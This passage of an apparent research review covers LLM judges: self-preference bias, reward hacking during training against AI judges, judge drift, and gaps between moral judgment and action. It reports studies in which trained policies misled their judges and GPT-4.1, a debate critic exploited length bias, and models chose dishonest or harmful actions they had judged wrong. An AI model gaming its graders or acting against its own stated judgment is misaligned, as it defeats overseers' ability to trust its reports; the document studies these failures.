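Even with long reasoning, the larger judge chose its own wrong answers more often than the smaller judge did in maths and on knowledge questions, and less often only in code. The long-reasoning judges were also different models judging different answers, so longer reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. Qwen2.5-72B, which had the highest rate in maths, was not part of this comparison.

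Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their correction and called the benefit of reasoning inconsistent. On knowledge questions, four of the five judges voted for their own wrong answers more often after reasoning. In maths, Qwen2.5-14B's excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points.

Their corrected figures are more favourable to reasoning than that conclusion suggests. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and test, including all five on the knowledge test. The number of questions differed greatly between the two conditions, so the comparison is rough. They also did not retest long reasoning, which had produced the largest reductions on code.

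### Open-ended answers and newer models

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that larger models favour their own answers less, from some of the same data that Roytburg and colleagues later used. The study, by a different team from the one behind the answer-key experiments, compared how often a judge preferred its own answers with how often a panel of three strong models preferred them. On AlpacaEval, the difference was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B.

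The two results can both be true because they measure different things. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, u the chance that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and v the chance that it does so when the answer is better. The difference from the panel is then

difference = (1 − a)u − a(1 − v).

The first term counts wins the judge wrongly gave itself, and the second counts wins it deserved but did not give itself. If a judge votes at random, u and v are both 0.5, and the difference is 0.5 − a. If such a judge writes the better answer in 8% of pairs, the difference is 42 percentage points, even though it has no preference for its own answers. This is close to the result for the 0.5B model, which voted almost at random in the later analysis.

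A small difference can also be misleading, because the undeserved wins a model gives itself can be offset by deserved wins it overlooks. The panel preferred Qwen2.5-32B's answers in 60.2% of pairs and the model preferred them in 62.8%, a difference of 2.6 points. But if the model votes for its own answer in about 22% of the pairs where that answer is worse, as Roytburg and colleagues found, it gives itself about 9 points of undeserved wins and must overlook about 6 points of deserved ones.

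Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models on pairs of answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of ten, and a pair counted as equal if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders in which the answers were shown, then subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when other models had written the pair.

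Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own answers, at 31 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at −23. The bias was not clearly related to the quality of a model's answers. Within families, it fell slightly from Gemma 3 12B (18 points) to 27B (15 points), and from about zero for Llama 3.2 3B to −15 for Llama 3.3 70B.

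These results are evidence against a general rule that larger models favour themselves more. But the method cannot distinguish whether a judge prefers its own text or a style that it also happens to use, and a few judges performed too poorly for their scores to be very informative. Kimi-K2-Thinking, for example, picked the clearly better of two answers only 51% of the time.

Reasoning before the verdict did not reliably help here either, and sometimes made the bias slightly worse. A better method was to have the judge compare relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity separately, then take the majority verdict, which reduced the bias of four strongly self-favouring models by an average of 31.5%.

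### When every answer is the model's own

In the usual self-judged loop, the policy writes every candidate answer, so adding the same bonus to every score matters only if the scale has an upper limit or the loop uses a pass mark. Suppose four answers deserve scores of 4.6, 4.2, 3.9 and 3.1 out of 5, and the judge adds 0.8 to each. The top two now both score 5, so training can't reward the better one more. If the pass mark is 4, the third answer now also passes.

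However, the bonus may be larger for answers that are more typical of the model. In *Beyond the Surface*, after a third model rewrote both sides' answers in one style, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the panel's verdict on its own answers by 7.2 points instead of 18.7. This suggests that part of self-preference is a preference for familiar writing. A judge with that preference would give its most typical answers the highest scores, including those that contain its most common mistakes. Training would then reinforce those mistakes, much as it does when the reward is the model's own confidence. None of these studies tested this within a training loop.

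Roytburg's correction matters less for training a model than for comparing models, because the policy learns the same mistake whether the judge accepted a wrong answer out of bias or poor judgment. The uncorrected rate is therefore more relevant, and it did not change consistently with size. From Qwen2.5-3B to Qwen2.5-72B, the probability that the model voted for its own wrong answer fell from 50% to 26% in code, but rose from 48% to 54% in maths and from 54% to 62% on knowledge questions.

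The larger model made fewer mistakes. In maths, the 3B model had 71 wrong answers to test and the 72B model had 20, so the expected number of votes for a wrong answer fell from about 34 to 11. That benefit shrinks if developers give the stronger model harder problems.

Even the uncorrected rate is only an approximation, because it comes from comparisons with another model's right answer. In a training loop, the judge must tell the policy's wrong answers from the same policy's right ones, which are likely to be more alike. The closest evidence is the earlier test in which two large models compared their own correct and faulty programs and did only somewhat better than guessing. Using a judge from another model family would remove the preference for its own writing, but would not catch mistakes that models from other families also accept.

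Self-preference has its full effect again when developers add answers from people or stronger models to the pool. The policy could learn something from those answers that it would not have produced itself, but a judge that prefers its own weaker work would label the better answer as rejected. Panickssery and colleagues found that all three of their models favoured their own summaries most strongly when the alternatives were written by people, though the human summaries were not necessarily better.

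## Whether a judge's test accuracy predicts how it holds up in training

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still fail in training, where the policy's answers move towards whatever the judge scores highly.

The false-positive rate shows how this can happen, because it is an average over different kinds of wrong answer. If a share pₖ of the wrong answers are of kind k, and the judge accepts a fraction fₖ of that kind, then

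false-positive rate = Σ pₖfₖ.

A fixed test holds constant the share pₖ of each kind of wrong answer. Training raises the share of any kind that the judge readily accepts, provided the policy sometimes writes it. Suppose one judge accepts 10% of every kind of wrong answer. Another accepts 2% of most kinds but all of a rare kind, which makes up 1% of the wrong answers in the test. The second judge looks safer because its false-positive rate on the test is only about 3%. But if training makes the rare kind dominant, the second judge's rate approaches 100%, while the first judge's stays at 10%.

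### Judges that reason and judges that do not

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) compared how well judges did on a fixed test with what happened when policies trained against those judges. The tasks were general requests with no answer key, so the researchers used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as a trusted judge, which scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples of its scores.

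The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights, learned to give a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, first learned to imitate the trusted judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded these judges for scores close to the trusted judge's. Each judge's weights stayed fixed while policies built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B trained against it for up to 1,200 steps. The trusted judge then scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

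Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached that judge's top score of 9 while the trusted judge's scores fell. With larger non-reasoning judges, the trusted judge's scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14B judge. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original policy did not help.

With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the trusted judge's scores kept rising too. The table compares these outcomes with each judge's agreement with the trusted judge on the fixed test, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

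| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Trusted judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given the trusted judge's criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, long reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed, lower than with long reasoning |
| 8B, reasoning not copied from the trusted judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, long reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
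| 4B, reasoning not copied from the trusted judge | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, short reasoning | 79.9 | Fell, more than with medium reasoning |

Judges' scores on the fixed test did not predict how the policies trained with them would turn out. Three judges scored about 86, but their policies had very different results, and the judge with the highest agreement still led to reward hacking.

But the high scores did not reflect better answers. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found that the policy consistently misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. Rewriting the trusted judge's instructions to target this behaviour did not stop it.

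The answers also misled GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training but was the judge on Arena-Hard-V2, a widely used benchmark. This 8-billion-weight policy scored 89.6% there on creative writing, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, came within two points of o3 on both creative writing and hard prompts. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower, so not every policy learns such a widely effective strategy.

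The reasoning judges may have copied the trusted judge so closely that they shared its weaknesses. When judges learned to reason without seeing the trusted judge's reasoning, each policy fooled only the judge it had trained against. A rising score from the trusted judge may therefore reflect shared weaknesses rather than the smaller judge's robustness. Zhou's audit of self-judged training avoided this problem by measuring accuracy with an answer key.

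### When the more accurate judge is less useful

Test accuracy can also be a poor guide even when no one has fooled the judge, because training needs a judge that can tell the policy's answers apart. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges check medical and scientific answers against written criteria. One version of the judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and another gave a score from 0 to 10.

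With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the 0-to-10 scores were less accurate in all four settings, measured against the majority verdict of three stronger models, but they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. The finer scale probably helped because it led to fewer ties. Most of the gains were small, however, and in another comparison accuracy and usefulness both fell when the judge checked all the criteria at once. Its accuracy was lower in seven of eight settings, and it produced the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons.

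*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 judges and reward models, which output a numeric score. On most of the benchmark, the task is to pick the one good answer out of four. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with how well a model picked the best of several finished answers, which is a similar task. The scores were less reliable for choosing a model to train against. Training results could drop sharply if the model being trained came from a different lineage than the reward model, so the highest scorer was not always the best choice. This counts in favour of self-judged training, where one model is both the judge and the model being trained, although a shared lineage can also mean shared blind spots.

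### Judges that meet newer answers

A judge's test score can go out of date even if no policy trains against that judge. In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on olympiad-style maths answers from older models, which solved about 25% of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from newer models, which solved about 45%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and a judge had to choose the right one in both orders, so guessing would score 25%.

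The table shows the results for judges trained with DPO and tested on new questions.

| Judge | Trained on older answers, tested on older | Trained on older answers, tested on newer | Trained on newer answers, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |

All three judges did worse on the newer answers, as did judges trained by two other methods. Across the nine combinations of model and method, the average drop was 3.6 percentage points. But the same three models did 3.5 points worse on the newer answers before being trained as judges. Most of the drop therefore probably came from mistakes that were harder to spot, not from training on old examples.

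The judges could still learn to spot many of those mistakes, as the last column shows. However, self-judged training updates an existing judge instead of training a new one. Singh and colleagues tested something similar by giving judges trained on older answers a second, shorter round of training on newer ones. At best, this raised the Llama judge's score to 38.4% and the Mistral-24B judge's to 66.1%, both lower than the scores from training on newer answers from the start.

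New questions lowered accuracy more than newer answers did. The Mistral-24B judge trained on newer answers scored 79.1% on fresh answers to questions from its training, but 69.7% on new questions. A test that reuses training questions can therefore greatly overstate a judge's accuracy on new ones.

### A frozen judge that its policy outgrew

The newer models in that study had not learned to please the judges. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers measured accuracy with an answer key, which did not affect the training.

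The researchers measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The coefficient fell steadily during training. The reward kept rising, but the policy's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Although the judge's weights never changed, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

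Debate slowed this decline. A critic argues that each solution is wrong, and the judge reads the solution and the critique before voting eight times. If six votes favour the solution, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The same model trains as both solver and critic, so the critic can improve along with the solver even though the judge cannot.

With debate, the judge's correlation with the truth stayed stable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and did not decline afterward. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap to that level. Kenton and colleagues considered the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

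Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. It then deteriorated faster, but when the policy could answer the critic, the policy nearly matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The weakened judge's correlation with the truth started lower than the normal judge's but fell at a similar rate. They suggested that this rate may matter more than the starting level, but a test before training measures only the starting level.

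Without word limits, the critic won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's length bias. Limits of 50 to 150 words solved this, but the researchers think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without some such restriction. They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems in which debate raised the policy's accuracy while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

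### Testing a judge that keeps changing

A judge's general capability may predict its robustness in training better than its test accuracy does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that among judges with similar accuracy before training, the more capable ones tended to hold up better during it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that policies exploited the more accurate of two small judges in all three training runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

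A low test score is still a useful warning, since a judge that cannot sort ordinary answers by quality provides little useful training signal. A high score shows that one version of the judge could sort one set of answers. That version at least remains in use if the judge is frozen, whereas every update replaces it in self-judged training.

Finding out whether the judge has started to accept the policy's new mistakes requires answers from the current policy, labelled with an outside check. Repeating the test after each round would not show this. A few hundred labelled answers would be enough to detect a large change. If a judge accepts 30% of 200 wrong answers, for example, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so a rise to 60% would be clear. In Rentschler and Roberts's runs, a few true answers also kept training from collapsing.

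Using another language model to label the answers would be less reliable, because the policies in Liu's study misled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Even accurate labels cover only the answers the policy has produced so far. In Liu's runs with reasoning judges, the trusted judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then increased sharply, probably because the policies had found a strategy that worked, so a check at step 600 might not have revealed a problem.

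## Whether the findings extend to judgments about values

Answer keys and test suites can provide trusted labels for mathematics and code, but not for most questions of harm, honesty or ethics. Correcting a judge on checkable tasks has only slightly improved its verdicts on other tasks. Even so, much of the hope for AI supervision began with judgments about harm.

### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt at Anthropic to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. The researchers first tested whether models could pick the more helpful, honest and harmless of two replies to a conversation. The test had 438 questions. Models already got well over 90% right on the 221 questions from earlier work, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of these, an evasive reply counted as worse than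 a harmless and helpful one.

Accuracy rose with model size, up to 52 billion weights. The larger models did considerably better when they reasoned in writing before choosing, and averaging five samples of reasoning improved accuracy a little more. The best results approached those of a model trained on several hundred thousand human preferences, and Bai and colleagues expected models above 52 billion weights to match it.

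However, the researchers decided which answers were right, and they used a fixed test. They also said that this kind of supervision can scale only if the supervisor's capability keeps pace with that of the model it supervises and the supervisor stays aligned with its developers' goals. The results by model size mainly concern the first condition.

A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), reports an exception to the trend in preference models, which score answers, trained on AI verdicts about particular behavioural traits. As larger models learned to identify those traits, they became less accurate on 500 general harmlessness questions on which four crowdworkers had agreed. A judge can thus improve on the criterion it was trained on while getting worse on a related one.

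### Newer and larger models

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and a trillion weights. The dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, an experiment that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto measured how strongly nine factors, such as age and the number of people at risk, affected each model's choices, then calculated the distance D between those nine numbers and the human averages. With S as model size, the distance fell roughly as

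D ∝ S^−0.10.

A model ten times larger was about 21% closer to people's judgments, and halving the distance would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reasoned at length were also closer, especially small ones.

A model whose judgments are closer to people's is not necessarily more ethical. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness, so if people favour high-status pedestrians, a model that ignores status counts as further from human judgment. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that models tend to express almost deterministic preferences where people's are more graded. If 60% of people prefer one kind of answer and the judge prefers it every time, training will push the policy to stop giving the other kind.

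*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 judges on 11,765 pairs of answers whose labels came from people, AI models or benchmarks. The pairs cover general quality as well as harm. The table shows the results for one model series.

| Qwen3.5 judge | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| 0.8B | 47.9% |
| 2B | 59.3% |
| 4B | 63.8% |
| 9B | 66.7% |
| 27B | 70.8% |
| 122B (10B active) | 69.0% |
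| 397B (17B active) | 69.1% |

The gains stop at 27 billion weights, but the two largest models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Cao and colleagues also screened the pairs using the 27B model's verdicts, which may have favoured that model. Even so, Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, reached only 72.7%.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about priorities. Greater capability cannot settle how much helpfulness to give up for a reduction in harm. When two judges preferred different answers, they still agreed 91.5% of the time on which answer was more harmful, provided that each judge's verdict stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. They agreed only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. This is a reason for caution about judgments of honesty, since models also gain almost nothing from checking their own factual answers. Without changing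 the judges themselves, Cao and colleagues then adjusted how much weight each judge's verdict gave to qualities such as harmfulness and detail, fitting the weights to the labels. Average agreement rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, a larger gain than from increasing model size from 9 to 27 billion parameters.

Judges are also better at identifying explicit harm, such as violence, than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026). In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), safety judges' performance against human labels fell close to chance when attacks on a model produced unusual answers or when the answers came from unfamiliar models. Training a model on its own judgments also changes its answers, so it could cause a similar drop.

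On ethical questions more broadly, larger models usually score higher, with many exceptions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models in several languages, and Qwen3.5-27B scored highest, ahead of the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps between languages. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) found that size strongly predicted how well models performed as moral assistants, but that the largest models within families underperformed.

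### Grading against a written constitution

A written constitution gives the judge a standard, but the judge still has to interpret it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

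The choice of judge therefore greatly affects the results. On the scenarios that divided OpenAI's models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by the judges' majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection counted as a failure. Much of the disagreement arose because the judges read the principles differently. The researchers had designed the scenarios to bring values into conflict, so judges would probably agree more on ordinary requests.

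In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to self-judging, in which each model judged its own answers against its developer's published rules. Anthropic's model approved 82% of its answers, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures measure consistency, and a lenient judge would raise them. Averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies gave similar results, so models' leniency towards their own answers probably explains little. The companies' scores are hard to compare because the rules differed, and Google's were a 2022 set for a research chatbot called Sparrow.

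A judge can follow a rule's wording and miss its purpose. Under OpenAI's document, for example, models should help prevent imminent harm, but should also add a disclaimer and give only generic advice. The judges marked answers as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, even though those instructions could have saved a life. A more capable judge might detect the conflict, but it would still need information about which instruction the developer wanted to take priority.

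Judging compliance with laws poses a similar problem. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) asked models to rate how well excerpts complied with AI regulation and compared their ratings with the median rating from human experts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the median exactly on 60% of excerpts. Some others were too lenient, so using them as judges in training would reward violations.

### What agreement can and cannot measure

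Without an answer key, a judge's "accuracy" is its agreement with people or with a stronger model. Two judges can have the same agreement score even if one is right far more often. Suppose people pick the better answer in 1,000 pairs and get 800 right. One judge is right 95% of the time, both on the pairs people got right and on those they got wrong. It agrees with 760 of the correct labels and 10 of the wrong ones, or 77% in all. A second judge repeats all 200 of the people's mistakes and agrees with 570 of their correct labels, so it also scores 77% but is right only 57% of the time. The example assumes that each pair has a right answer, which some questions about values may not.

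Human labels can also change when the instructions to labelers change. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless answer, which rewarded evasive refusals. For Constitutional AI, it told them to prefer answers that explained the model's objections. Under the new instructions, the harmlessness score of a model trained on the old labels fell late in training, probably because the model had become more evasive. A judge that matched the old labels would also have seemed to get worse.

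Expert panels give better labels, but once a judge agrees with experts as well as experts agree with each other, more labels of the same kind can't show whether it is still improving. GPT-4.1 reached that level in *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional questions. Its agreement with experts had a kappa of 0.605, compared with 0.589 between two experts and 0.535 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found that some judges agreed with the human consensus more than people typically agree with each other, and noted that this could mean either greater reliability or oversimplification.

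A panel is more informative if it re-examines the cases where the judge and the labels differ, without knowing which verdict is the judge's. Comparing reasons as well as verdicts, as *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) does, can also reveal a judge that reaches the same verdicts as people for different reasons and may disagree with them on new cases.

Sometimes the labels turn out to be at fault. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, which scores models' analyses of moral dilemmas against rubrics written by philosophers. They found that 44% of the rubrics broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those rubrics raised models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

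Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights captured 81% to 86% of the philosophers' points, and frontier models captured 84% to 89%. In ordinary written analyses, the small models scored 54% to 58% and the frontier models 68% to 72%. Size seems to matter less for listing moral considerations than for using them. But another language model decided which points counted as captured, so these figures also depend on its judgment.

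In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) compared using language models to judge other models to "having the students mark each other's homework". They tested eight models without a judge by adding irrelevant details to 1,000 moral cases and checking whether the models still identified the same morally relevant features, which they largely did. But a model that always overlooks the same feature would also pass, so the method depends on earlier evidence that models handle the original cases well.

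Researchers could test a judge for drift by inserting a lie or a dangerous omission into a sound answer and checking whether the judge prefers the original. A judge that has drifted should start to miss such flaws, while one that has surpassed its labellers should still catch them. However, the test can't confirm that a judge is right about problems its testers never noticed.

Researchers could check some judgments against later outcomes, such as whether people who followed a piece of advice came to harm or whether a disputed claim proved false. None of the studies of value judgments described here did so. Outcomes are slow to arrive, and they cannot settle questions such as whether breaking a promise was justified.

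### Judging well and acting well

A model can know which answer people would endorse and still behave differently. Better judgments are therefore evidence only of what the model knows. Whether training on those judgments changes behaviour is a separate question.

In Constitutional AI, a feedback model compared 182,831 pairs of answers for harmfulness, and training on those comparisons produced an assistant that crowdworkers rated as more harmless than assistants trained on human labels. Too much training made the assistant harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The feedback model was separate from the assistant, so the experiment does not show whether judging and behaviour improve together. When *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) applied the method to Llama 3 8B, harmlessness improved by 40% and helpfulness fell by 9%, with signs that the model's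 output was degrading.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured both judging and acting in the same model. Each of 248 scenarios puts someone under pressure to do wrong. In one, Dana, a hospital administrator, can report the true average emergency-room wait of 38 minutes, or enter 29 and secure a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model first says what Dana should do. In a separate conversation, it takes Dana's role and must choose from the same options.

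OLMo-3-7B judged the honest entry to be right but chose the false one in 20 of 32 attempts. In about one in five of the scenarios that passed screening, it usually took an action it had judged wrong, and this was less common when the pressure was removed. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar gap between judgment and action. The test detected no such gap in Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same base weights as Llama, so the gap depends on later training as well as on what the base model has learned.

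The models could reason before judging but had to choose an action immediately by naming a letter, which may account for part of the gap between their judgments and their actions. When OLMo-3 and Llama 3.1 reasoned about the stakes before acting, their choices moved closer to their judgments. But reasoning also made OLMo-3 more likely to follow a written rule when doing so would harm an absent third party. All the models were fairly small, so the results do not show whether the gap shrinks with size.

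*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) tested how training on a judge's verdicts affects a model's behaviour. The researchers used documents and examples to teach OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a constitution of five rules, then trained it with reinforcement learning while Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers against the rules. Two of the rules were preferences new to the model, for certain cheeses and for America. The model adopted both, almost always choosing the listed cheese and the American company.

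The policy's conduct improved less consistently. It exploited flawed grading less often on short written tasks, but about as often as before on one set of coding tasks. In simulated agent tasks, it took harmful actions somewhat more often under two of the three versions of the constitution, and about as often as before under the third. It lied less often on factual questions after training on the documents and examples, but returned almost to its original rate after training on the judge's verdicts. The judge was already a stronger model than the policy, so a better judge alone might not have prevented this.

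Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, it gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model that had never learned the constitution. After 120 steps, the two models did so at about the same rate. The model that had learned the constitution reasoned that its rules did not apply in 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the other model. In one case, it reasoned that a makeshift knife was "just a small weapon".
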